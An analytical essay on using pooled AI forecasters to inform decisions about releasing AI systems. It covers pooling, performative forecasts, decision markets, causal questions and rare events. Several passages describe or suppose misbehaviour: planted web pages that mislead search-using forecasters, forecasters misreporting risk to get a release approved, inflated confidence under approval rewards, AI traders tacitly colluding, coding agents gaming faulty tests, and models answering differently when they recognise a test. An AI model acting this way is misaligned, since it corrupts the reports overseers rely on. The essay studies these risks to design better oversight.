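The operator could instead give weight only to forecasters with a good record. New copies would then have no influence, but neither would a better forecaster that had just arrived. A patient attacker could also build a good record by copying market prices on ordinary questions, then lie about the one release it cared about. Alternatively, the operator could give each developer or organization one vote, however many forecasters it enters. That requires checking who runs each forecaster, and it gives a careless team as much influence as a careful one.

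In a market with real money, an attacker gains nothing by splitting $161 among a hundred accounts, because the cost of moving the price doesn't depend on the sequence of trades. But the market loses this protection against copies if the operator gives every AI agent a free starting budget, as many experiments do. Each extra copy then brings its own money, and the market is as vulnerable to duplicates as an average is.

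### Planted pages

Most AI forecasters search the web, so someone can influence all of them at once by publishing a false page that they are likely to find. Suppose a hundred forecasters would each give an 8% chance of an incident, but they all read an invented report of a successful safety test and halve their odds. Each now gives 4.2%, so the median, the linear pool and the log-odds pool are all 4.2%, and the overseer releases the system.

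No pooling formula can correct an error that every forecaster shares, and neither could a market of the same forecasters. They would all agree that 4.2 cents was the right price, so none of them would expect to profit from trading against it, and the attacker wouldn't have risked any money.

Pooling rules help only if a good share of the forecasters never see the page. In this example, both the median and the linear pool stay above 6% as long as no more than half of the forecasters have read it. An operator could arrange this by giving some forecasters the open web and others only a checked collection of documents. If the first group gave 4% and the second 8%, the operator would know to look at what the first group had read. But the second group would also miss genuine news, so someone would have to check the report itself to rule out that the gap appeared because the system really had passed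 a new test.

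## Forecasts that change the decision they inform

A forecast can also turn out wrong without anyone trying to distort it, because people act on it. Suppose a developer takes more precautions before a release when the published pooled forecast is higher, so that the incident rate is 12% minus 0.8 times the forecast. A published forecast of 10% leads to enough precautions to bring the rate down to 4%. If the forecast is 4%, the developer takes fewer precautions and the rate is 8.8%. The forecast p matches the resulting incident rate only when p = 12% − 0.8p, which gives about 6.7%.

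*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) calls such a forecast a fixed point. One way to find it is to publish a forecast, measure the incident rate that follows, publish that rate as the next forecast, and repeat. In this example, the forecasts would run 10%, 4%, 8.8%, 5.0%, 8.0% and so on, coming within half a percentage point of 6.7% after nine revisions. Each revision would need enough releases to measure the rate, so this could take decades with AI systems.

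If the rate changes continuously with the forecast, at least one fixed point exists, but there may be several. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, where readers withdraw their money if the forecast worries them. If the newspaper published a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90%, the chance of a run would match it. All three forecasts are calibrated, so a record of past outcomes couldn't show which one the newspaper should have published.

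A decision threshold makes the incident rate jump, so there may be no fixed point. Suppose 8% of systems like this one cause an incident if released, and the question is whether this system will cause one this year. If the pooled forecast is 8%, the overseer delays the release and no incident happens. If it is 6% or less, the overseer releases the system and the probability is 8%. No forecast matches the probability that results from it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes the same problem with a forecast of Covid-19 cases that triggers social distancing.

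They solve this by asking for a conditional forecast, the probability of an event given that some other event or decision occurs. The question "If the overseer releases the system, will it cause an incident?" has a correct answer, 8%, whatever the overseer does after hearing it. This works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely by changing whether the condition is met. If the developer also adds precautions after reading the forecast, the condition has to specify those precautions too.

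### Why the honest forecast stops getting the best score

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty on the assumption that the forecast doesn't influence the event. If publishing p leads to an incident rate of f, the expected Brier score is

(p − f)² + f(1 − f).

The first term penalises a forecast that differs from the true rate. The second is the uncertainty of the outcome, which a forecaster normally can't change but can in the example with precautions. The honest forecast of 6.7% makes the first term zero but leaves the second at 0.062. A forecast of 15% leads the developer to take enough precautions to bring the rate to zero, so the second term becomes zero and the expected score is 0.15², or 0.0225. The forecaster therefore does best by publishing a number that is 15 points too high. The overseer then sees 15% and delays a release that would have caused no incident.

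Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every strictly proper scoring rule has this weakness in some cases, even when there is only one fixed point. Under fairly mild assumptions about how outcomes respond to forecasts, the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point. They also showed that, under the Brier score, the gap between the best-scoring report and the rate it produces is at most the report's distance from 50% multiplied by the strength of the forecast's influence (0.8 in the example). This limit is loosest for forecasts of rare events, which are far from 50%. Even if a one-point change in the forecast moves the incident rate by only a tenth of a point, a best-scoring report of 6% can differ from the rate it produces by up to 4.4 points.

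A forecaster can do this without being designed to. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists several ways it could arise, including selection. In the example, an overseer that tried several forecasters in turn and kept the one with the best Brier score would keep the alarmist.

Pooling helps because it limits each forecaster's control over the published number, to only 1% in a linear pool of a hundred forecasters. When each tries to improve its own score, they settle on about 6.9%, close to the honest forecast of 6.7%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a similar result for a model of prediction markets in which every trader has little weight. But this protection depends on the forecasters pursuing separate scores. A hundred runs of one model, trained on their joint score, could learn to act as a single forecaster and bring the published number back to 15%.

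Changing the scoring rule is less promising. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for yes-or-no events, some rules can make the error arbitrarily small if the forecast's influence has a known limit. But these rules reward accuracy exponentially more at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained on one might forecast badly over much of the probability range. With three or more outcomes, no rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Chan (2022) also found in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* that proper rules can reward manipulation, and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids this in a model where the user can carry out audits.

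### Decision markets and void contracts

A decision market uses conditional forecasts to choose between actions. In Hanson's original proposal, each action has its own market, and the decision-maker takes the action with the best forecast. The markets for the other actions are void and their traders get their money back, because nobody will find out what those actions would have led to.

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) shows how a market can reward a false forecast when its prices determine the decision. A manager wants to hire whichever of two software developers is more likely to finish a project on time. Market prices put A's chance at 60% and B's at 80%, but an expert believes the right figures are 70% and 80%. If the expert corrects only A's price, the manager hires B, A's market is void, and the expert earns nothing. If the expert also pushes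 B's price below 70%, the manager hires A and the expert earns the reward for correcting A's price. The expert loses nothing on the false forecast about B, because B isn't hired and nobody can check it.

The incentive is worse in a release decision. Suppose the contract pays $1 if the system causes an incident after release, and is void if the overseer delays. It trades at 4 cents under the logarithmic rule with b at $100, and the last trader to arrive has read a test report and knows that the probability of an incident is 30%. Raising the price to 30 cents would earn that trader $38 on average if the contract settled, but at that price the overseer delays the release and the trader earns nothing. The trader can profit only by keeping the price too low to cause a delay, and stopping at 5.9 cents would earn about $10 on average.

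Void contracts also leave a gap in the record. If the overseer always delays when the price is above 6 cents, no contract with a final price above 6 cents settles. The overseer can learn whether 4% forecasts come true 4% of the time, but not whether 8% forecasts were too high.

### Releasing a dangerous system by lottery

Chen and colleagues proved that a market can give every trader a strict incentive to report honestly on every action only if the decision-maker takes each action with a nonzero probability, whatever the forecasts are. Their proof considers an action the decision-maker is certain not to take. Two traders who disagree only about that action will see the same outcomes and could collect the same payments, so no payment rule can make both strictly prefer to report what they believe.

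When every action has some chance of being taken, the operator can correct the incentive with a simple change to the scoring. The operator scores the forecast for the action taken with a proper scoring rule, then divides the score by the probability of taking that action. The forecast for an action with a 1% chance pays 100 times as much if that action is taken, so its expected reward doesn't depend on how likely the action was. In the release example, suppose the overseer releases with 99% probability when the forecast is below the threshold and 1% when it is above. The honest warning is again worth $38 on average and the muted one still about $10, so the trader gives the honest warning.

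This means the overseer must sometimes release a dangerous system on purpose. If 1,000 systems each had a 30% chance of causing an incident, a 1% lottery would release about ten of them and cause about three incidents. If an incident counts as a loss of 100 and a delay as a loss of 6, releasing those ten instead of delaying them adds an expected loss of 240, or 0.24 for each of the 1,000 systems. That might be acceptable in exchange for honest forecasts if the incidents were data leaks. It plainly isn't acceptable if an incident could kill many people, and an overseer that announced such a lottery would probably not go through with it when a dangerous system was selected. Traders who expected it to back out would lose the incentive the lottery was meant to create.

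Lowering the chance of release in the lottery makes the payments larger. With a 1% chance, a trader who raised the price from 4 to 30 cents would risk about $3,200 instead of $32. The operator's maximum loss in a market that opened at 5 cents would rise from $300 to $30,000. With a chance of one in a million, it would be $300 million, and Chen and colleagues show that it grows without limit as the chance approaches zero. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) also identifies large losses as a problem, and adds that small probabilities make the forecasters' rewards highly variable.

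An overseer could use the lottery to decide on a milder step, such as a trial with a thousand users. The traders would then have a reason to be honest about the trial, but their payments still wouldn't depend on incidents that appear only at full scale.

### Honest forecasts without a lottery

In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) instead ask a single expert for a recommendation and reward the expert according to the outcome. The overseer could deduct 6 points from an AI adviser's score for a delay and 100 points for an incident. The adviser would then expect to lose fewer points from a delay exactly when it put the probability of an incident above 6%. This needs no lottery, but the overseer gets a yes or no from one adviser, not a probability from a pool. Boeken and colleagues show how to get an honest probability as well, by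 adding a suitably scaled proper score to such a reward. Both methods require the overseer to put a number on the harm, and an adviser trained on the wrong number will give the wrong advice.

Hudson avoids that requirement by making forecasters compete. Each forecaster's reward is its own score minus the average score of the others, so the rewards add up to zero. If all the forecasters know the true probabilities, none can gain by steering the overseer towards a more predictable action, because the others' scores would improve by the same amount. Hudson tested this in a toy setting with eight actions and eight outcomes. A model trained in the ordinary way learned to influence the choice. It became more accurate about the chosen action and less accurate about the rest, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Competition prevented this, and it also corrected models that had already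 learned to influence the choice.

The theory assumes that all the forecasters have the same information, which is hard for an overseer to ensure. Suppose one forecaster knows that the risk of release is 30% and another believes it is 4%, and the overseer averages their reports. If the better-informed forecaster honestly reports 30%, the average is 17%, so the overseer delays release and the forecaster is paid zero. If it reports 7.9% instead, the average falls just under 6%, so the overseer releases the system and the forecaster expects to beat its rival. Under another of Hudson's decision rules, the overseer considers only the most favourable forecast for each action. The better-informed forecaster would then report 30% honestly, but the overseer would have committed to ignoring the warning. Hudson leaves the case of forecasters with different information to future work.

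### Given release, or because of release

An honest and accurate conditional forecast can still answer the wrong question. Suppose 30% of candidate systems have a certain flaw, and a flawed system causes an incident 30% of the time. A test catches 80% of flawed systems and passes every sound one, and the overseer releases only systems that pass.

Of 100 candidates, 30 have the flaw and the test catches 24 of them. The overseer releases the other 76, of which 6 have the flaw, so the probability of an incident given release is 6/76 × 30%, or 2.4%. A market in the conditional contract would reach 2.4 cents before anyone had run the test, because traders know the contract is void if the system fails the test. An overseer in a hurry might see 2.4 cents, conclude the system is safe, and release it without testing it. The probability of an incident would then be 30% × 30%, or 9%.

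| Question | Probability of an incident | Decision it suits |
|---|---|---|
| What if we release a system that has passed? | 2.4% | Whether to release after a pass |
| What if we release without testing? | 9% | Whether to skip the test |
| What if we release a system that has failed? | 30% | Whether to overrule a failed test |
| What share of all candidates will cause an incident under the present policy? | 1.8% | How many incidents to prepare for |

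The 2.4% forecast is calibrated and uses everything the traders know. It is the right probability for a system that has passed the test, and since it is below the 6% threshold, the overseer should release that system. To decide whether to skip the test, the overseer needs a causal forecast, which gives the probability of the outcome if the system were released regardless of its test result. Statisticians write the 2.4% forecast as P(Y | X) and the causal forecast as P(Y | do(X)), where "do" means that someone sets X from outside instead of observing it.

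With the same figures but no test, the overseer's best choice is to delay every system, at a cost of 6 each, since releasing them all would cost 9 each. With the test, the average cost is 24% × 6 for the delays plus 1.8% × 100 for the incidents, or 3.24. The test is therefore worth up to 2.76 per system, which nobody could work out from the price of 2.4 cents alone.

Alexander gives a political example. If a bad economy makes voters choose the Democrats and then continues after the election, a forecast of the economy given a Democratic win will be gloomy, even if voting for them does no harm. A market pays on observable events, so it can't directly settle whether one event caused another. The lottery would help here too, since a coin toss doesn't depend on whether a system is flawed. If the overseer released some systems at random, without looking at the test, and settled contracts only on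 those, the price would be 9 cents.

AI forecasters offer another method. According to Alexander, experts at the Forecasting Research Institute regard a causal forecast as a combination of conditional ones, with the relevant background conditions held fixed. In the release example, the only extra condition needed is whether the system has passed the test. Ten yes-or-no conditions would mean 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people to forecast but not for an AI system. At least one company tries something like this, though Alexander knows of no studies of how well it works. The method fails if a relevant condition is left out. If the overseer has seen an internal report that the forecasters don't know about, the decision to release still carries information that they haven't separated from the effect of the release.

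### How AI forecasters do on conditional questions

AI forecasters' strong results on ordinary questions may not carry over to conditional ones. Alexander reported in November 2026 that the institute had tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse. The systems seemed not to fully understand what a conditional question meant. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters. They were working on a benchmark that should give a better measure within a few months.

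Some companies already sell conditional forecasts. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* describes a system that forecasts an outcome with the condition true and with it false, producing both forecasts together so that they don't contradict each other. Both can still be wrong, and they may be only conditional when the customer needs to know the condition's causal effect.

Scoring a causal forecast requires seeing what happens both with and without the action, but the real world provides only one of these outcomes. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026, June version) describes how the institute's researchers get both by using Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which five computer-controlled civilizations compete. They save a game at turn 60 and give the forecaster a written report on its state. Then they copy the saved game, make one change, such as switching a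 civilization's form of government or adding 500 gold pieces to its treasury, and let the game continue. They score forecasts about the changed game against what happens in that game. In a control test, adding a condition that changed nothing barely affected Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score (0.165 against 0.169), so conditional wording alone didn't seem to confuse that model.

In November, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in a new version of *ForecastBench-Sim*. They played eight Freeciv games to turn 60 and then replayed the rest of each game 1,000 times with different random numbers. The share of replays in which an event happened gave its true probability, so they could compare forecasts with probabilities instead of single outcomes. They asked 24 models for a forecast, revealed one fact about the later part of the game, and asked again.

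When the revealed fact changed the true probability by more than 5 percentage points, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they moved them by the wrong amount, and on average the second forecast was no better than the first. The second forecast's mean squared distance from the true probability was 0.119, compared with 0.064 for a baseline that ignored the revealed fact and used the frequency of similar events in other games. None of the 24 models beat that baseline.

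This doesn't show that conditions are the main difficulty. On unconditional questions with mid-range probabilities, even the best model also scored worse than the base rate in Freeciv (0.103 against 0.074). The models mostly ran at their lowest reasoning setting, so a full forecasting system might do better. Still, an error in the size of an update matters a great deal near a threshold. A forecaster that starts at 9% should drop to 2.4% when it learns that the system has passed the test. If it drops only to 7%, the overseer still delays, even though the forecast moved in the right direction.

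The causal questions in the November study used an epidemic simulator instead. Models read a report of the disease's parameters and its course over 20 days, then forecast how many people would catch it if 25%, 50% or 90% of the population received a vaccine. All 23 models in the analysis beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine, and more capable models generally did better. The report gave them the mechanism of the disease, which probably made this easier. Even so, without a vaccine, only 7 of 24 models beat standard epidemic equations run on the same report, and nobody has comparable equations for incidents caused by AI systems.

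Alexander suggests that the gaps between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasting may be similar in games and in the real world, even if the real world is harder to forecast overall. This is a reasonable starting point, but Freeciv has fixed rules and simple computer players, and the June paper warns that skill there may not transfer to worlds with adaptive, human-like opponents. *CivWorldBench* (2026), another benchmark built on the game, states that good scores do not validate policy recommendations for human societies.

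### Forecasters with a stake in the answer

The discussion so far has assumed that forecasters aim only to get good scores. A developer's own model might also prefer a particular release decision, especially if the system under review is its successor or a new version of itself. Nobody knows to what extent current models have such preferences, but training that rewarded a model whenever a project went ahead could create one by accident.

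A small stake in the decision can be enough to make a forecaster misreport. Suppose a release is worth 0.01 to the forecaster, on the scale of the Brier score, and the forecaster knows about the 6% threshold. Reporting 6% when it believes p worsens its expected score by (p − 0.06)². That penalty is less than 0.01 for any belief between 6% and 16%, so the forecaster reports 6% whenever it believes the risk of an incident is in that range. If it believes the risk is 30%, the penalty would be 0.0576, which is more than the release is worth to it, so it reports 30%.

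In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this for AI agents that state their confidence before acting and gain from approval. Any approval rule that depends on the stated confidence gives such an agent a reason to distort it. But a sharp threshold can still be the overseer's best rule, so the overseer can't simply remove it. The number of outcomes needed to detect the distortion grows with the inverse square of its size. If an agent believed 8% but stated 6%, detecting the difference would again take about 740 settled questions.

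Lovén and colleagues also ran experiments in which they generated several answers with open-weight models and kept the one with the highest reward. When they rewarded approval, the selected answers expressed inflated confidence, as the theory predicts. Because the inflation came from the selection, the experiments show what such a reward would favour, but not that models inflate their confidence unprompted. One remedy they identify is to separate the roles, so that the system that states the probability gains nothing from approval. The overseer would then not rely on the developer's model to judge the developer's release. Pooling that model's forecast with 99 others would limit its influence, unless many of the others came from systems built on the same model.

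AI traders can also make a price less informative even when they have no interest in the overseer's decision. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which informed traders learned by trial and error. The traders learned to earn more than they would have under competition, without any agreement, communication or intent to collude. One way they did this was with price-trigger strategies, in which each trader holds back as long as it can infer from the price that the others are holding back too. Because the traders held back, less of their private information reached the price, which made it less accurate.

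Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion requires an agreement. Whether the behavior counts as collusion makes little difference to the overseer. If one agent has seen a warning sign in the test logs and trades on it only a little, the price stays too low whether or not anyone conspired. However, Dou and colleagues studied simple learning algorithms, and language models may behave differently in a market that opens once for a single release.

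One line of instructions can also make language-model agents more likely to cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests of their code was faulty. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code that failed the test. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test, but 7% of agents working alone did so. In teams that shared a record of each member's work, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. The difference came from a line in the team instructions, which told agents that their code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave the same line to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated.

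In later rounds, the record also showed the code that teammates had submitted and marked whatever passed the tests as accepted, so the programmers could copy a cheat that worked. Forecasters that can read one another's work might do the same, for instance if one of them found that forecasts just under the threshold always passed. Mentioning the threshold in the prompt may also be unwise, since one sentence about what counts as acceptable had a large effect on the programmers.

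None of these studies shows AI forecasters misreporting to sway an oversight decision. The simulated traders were after profit, Vaid's agents were trying to pass a test, and Lovén and colleagues chose the inflated answers themselves. An operator could test for this directly by giving a forecaster the same evidence about a release several times, changing only the developer's name and whether the prompt mentions the threshold. If the forecast fell from 8% to 5% when the named developer was the one that built the forecaster, that would be a warning, although there might also be good grounds for expecting that developer to be more careful than others.

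However, a model may recognise the comparison as a test and answer differently because of it. A calibration record wouldn't reveal this, because most of its questions, such as those about football matches and share prices, affect no oversight decision, and a forecaster could easily tell them apart from a question about whether its own developer may release a new system. Such comparisons may also get harder to carry out. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, draws on 25 expert interviews to assess how AI systems may become harder to audit before deployment, monitor in operation and investigate after an incident.

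## Rare, distant and unprecedented events

A pool can have an excellent record on ordinary questions and still be unreliable about an AI release. Half the questions on ForecastBench, where AI systems now match superforecasters, come from data series with a long history. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, gives examples such as whether Summer McIntosh will still hold a swimming world record in a month, and whether riots in the Philippines will exceed their average over the past year. The prompt for these questions includes the current value, and a forecaster can do well by checking how often such values change. A serious incident caused by a new AI system may be rare, may take years to appear, and may have no precedents to count.

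### How many clean cases it takes

If each of n independent releases has a probability p of causing an incident, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p after n clean releases is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

| Probability to rule out | Clean releases needed | Time at one release a month |
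|---|---|---|
| 6% | 49 | 4 years |
| 1% | 299 | 25 years |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 250 years |

The last row matters for severe harms. If an incident would cost 6,000 instead of 100 and a delay still costs 6, the threshold drops from 6% to 0.1%. A single incident also raises the number of releases needed to rule out 6% from 49 to 78.

These numbers hold only if the releases are independent. Suppose 50 clean releases consist of ten families of five systems, and the systems in each family always succeed or fail together because they share a base model. The overseer then has only ten independent cases, and the upper bound is 26%. If the correlation within each family is 0.5, the 50 releases count as about 17 independent ones, and the bound is about 16%. The past releases must also resemble the next one. After four years of monthly releases, the oldest cases would involve systems far weaker than the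 one under review.

Ruling out 6% is a stricter standard than the decision rule, which compares the threshold with the best estimate. If an overseer starts by treating every incident rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, Laplace's rule of succession gives a risk of 1/(n + 2) for the next release after n releases without an incident. That risk falls below 6% after 15 such releases. But the estimate depends heavily on the starting assumption, and 15 releases are too few to correct a bad one.

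The same arithmetic applies to checking a forecaster. Suppose the events one forecaster rates at 1% happen 1% of the time, and the events another rates at 1% happen 3% of the time. Over 50 such questions, the chance that none of the events happens is 61% for the first forecaster and 22% for the second, so seeing no events is only weak evidence that a forecaster's 1% forecasts are accurate.

### Scores that hide errors about rare events

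An average Brier score is a poor measure of skill on rare events because they contribute so little to it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 questions about coin-flip events and 50 about events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster with perfect foresight on the rare events and no skill on the coin flips scores about 0.125. A forecaster with no skill on the rare events that improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the coin flips scores about 0.10, which looks clearly better. An overseer who relied on these averages to choose a forecaster for release decisions would wrongly choose the second, which has no skill on rare events.

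A logarithmic score is more sensitive than the Brier score to errors about rare events. If an event has a 1% chance and a forecaster says 0.01%, the expected Brier score gets worse by 0.0001, the same as for saying 10% when the chance is 11%. A logarithmic score penalizes the first error 67 times as much as the second. Lee and colleagues scored questions about extreme outcomes separately on a logarithmic scale for this reason, citing earlier findings that good calibration overall doesn't translate well to rare events. In their simulated worlds, the models' upper quantiles (such as the 95% quantile, which the outcome should exceed only 5% of the time) were also too low at longer timescales, so very large outcomes happened more often than the models predicted.

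*Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) shows that judging forecasters only on the disasters that occurred discredits even the most skilful ones when outcomes are hard to predict. Among releases that caused incidents, a forecaster who gave every release a 99% chance of an incident would have the best record. The only remedy the paper offers is to evaluate all the cases, including the many in which nothing happened.

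### Very small probabilities depend on how one asks

People can make useful distinctions between small probabilities. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum quotes the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman, who found with colleagues that human forecasters gained the most from precise numbers when probabilities were very small. His example is telling 5% from 2%, which is about the range that matters for a 6% threshold. This finding doesn't show that anyone can tell one in ten thousand from one in a million.

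Probability estimates for very unlikely events are unstable. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post about the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, describes how people in most situations treat a tiny probability as zero, but treat it as much larger than it is when someone asks them to think about it. Asking for a forecast of a catastrophe may therefore raise the estimate an overseer receives.

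The scale on which people answer also affects their estimates. In one survey, members of the public answered in odds instead of percentages, guided by examples such as a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning. Their median probability of human extinction before 2100 was 1 in 15 million, roughly a million times lower than when people answered in percentages. For extinction caused by AI, it was 1 in 30 million. People who think in percentages may write 1% for anything very unlikely, which would make their estimates too high. But the examples could also have made the odds too low, so there is little reason to trust either set of numbers.

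AI forecasters learned from human writing, so they may not be immune to this. An operator can check by asking for the same forecast as a percentage, as odds of 1 in N, and as the expected number of incidents in 10,000 such releases. Suppose the answers are 2%, 1 in 5,000 and 40. If the operator delays any release with a risk above 0.1%, the first and third answers mean delay and the second means release, so the decision would depend on how the question was worded.

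### Distant questions

The best evidence on long-range forecasts comes from the same tournament, which in 2022 asked 169 experts and superforecasters 172 questions about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 short-run questions that had settled by the time it was written. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The pooled forecast, the median, was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

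This is partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change works well on such questions but fails when a new kind of system causes a new kind of harm.

The tournament also found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100. An overseer therefore can't settle a disagreement about distant risks by choosing the side with the better short-run scores. Forecasting skill may still help at long range, since 38 questions measure an individual's skill only roughly and nobody yet knows whose long-range estimates are right.

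Some distant questions lack a clear outcome, so researchers ask forecasters to predict how a future panel of experts will judge what happened. The answers are easy to misread, because someone who answers 20% may be certain of what will happen but expect a fifth of the panel to disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct its account of one such question, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*, which presents a panel survey on the future of AI.

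### The record on AI progress

Forecasts of AI progress are the closest thing to a test of how well people forecast unprecedented technology, and forecasters have mostly underestimated the speed of progress. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% probability, and domain experts 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, the average probability given to the actual outcomes was 9.7% among superforecasters and 24.6% among experts.

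According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year at only 5%. The prize offers a million dollars for solving each of seven famous mathematical problems. In September, OpenAI released a solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof ran to 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof checkers.

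Longer-range forecasts had done no better. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054. The survey appears in Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which also scores his own forecasts. He had given a Millennium problem a 7% chance by the end of 2027. His list includes these:

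| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
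| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd and most other forecasters did correctly expect no large effects on GDP or employment by now. In a survey of forecasts for 2025, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* names only one exception, the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. Some respondents had assumed that AI companies would be reluctant to report high scores on it. Questions about incidents have the same complication, because how they resolve may depend on what a developer discloses.

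Some forecasters erred the other way. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast development. They later revised this to about 75%. Yet even that scenario had the largest AI company earning only $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

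It can also be hard to tell whether a forecast has failed. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best model would complete about half of software tasks that were about 24 hours long. In March, Cotra (2026) judged in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this forecast was much too conservative, because a new model had already reached an estimated 12 hours. But the 95% interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, since the benchmark contained few tasks long enough to test the model.

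### One surprise or many

Alexander notes that some experts don't think forecasters have a special problem with AI. One argument for their view is that several misses may reflect a single surprise. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave the four AI outcomes probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3%. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000, and the forecasters would look very poorly calibrated. If all four depended on whether AI progress sped up, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, which is still a bad result but one that calibrated forecasters will occasionally get.

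Todd's account of his own errors fits this argument. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether a faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so many of his forecasts fell halfway between it and the older trend. The faster trend continued, so those forecasts were all too low. He also treated a rise in a score from 2% to 4% as small, although on a steady logarithmic trend it is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Forecasters who make such mistakes about AI may still be well calibrated on elections. The tournament's participants were too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't simply sceptical of new technology.

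The Millennium forecast alone is also weak evidence, because the outcome favours a forecaster who said 50% over one who said 5% by only a factor of ten.

The argument is less convincing as a defence of forecasts about AI itself. Forecasters underestimated the speed of AI progress in 2022, had years of results to learn from, and underestimated it again in 2026. A single unlucky draw doesn't explain repeated errors in the same direction after feedback. The common cause used to excuse their record elsewhere is the speed of AI progress, and a release decision may well depend on that speed. An overseer can accept that the pool is calibrated in general and still distrust its forecasts of AI progress.

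It's much less clear which way to correct the number. If the forecasters underestimate what the new system can do, they may underestimate the harm it can cause or how well it will help prevent incidents. Dickerson and colleagues found that forecasting platforms overestimated the chances of technology events, which suggests lowering a forecast. But the record on AI capabilities suggests raising a forecast about a dangerous capability. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that even people with a good record on AI capabilities have a worse one on politics and economics, where extending a trend line often doesn't work. Incidents depend partly on how people use or attack a system, so a forecaster who foresaw the mathematics results wouldn't necessarily be good at forecasting incidents.

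### Checks that need no outcome

An overseer who can't wait for outcomes can still look for contradictions. If a forecaster gives two rival parties a 60% chance each of winning the same election, a trader can sell it a contract on each for 60 cents, collect $1.20, and pay out no more than $1. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this idea into a measure of inconsistency, the profit that a trader could guarantee against a market maker quoting the forecaster's probabilities. For an event given probability a and its opposite given b, the measure is

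−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

The measure is zero when the forecasts for an incident and for no incident add up to 100%. A result of 0.01 or more counts as a failure, and forecasts of 50% and 60% produce roughly that. Forecasts of 8% for an incident and 80% for no incident give 0.03. Forecasts of 50% and 38% fall short of 100% by the same 12 points but give only 0.015, because the same gap raises the measure more when a forecast is near 0% or 100%.

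Several of their ten checks suit a release decision. An incident within 90 days can't be more likely than an incident within a year. Two wordings of the same question should get the same answer. A forecaster might give the system a 76% chance of passing a safety test, with a 2.4% risk of an incident if it passes and 30% if it fails. Those numbers imply an overall risk of 9%. If the forecaster gives 4% when asked for the overall risk directly, at least one of its four numbers is wrong.

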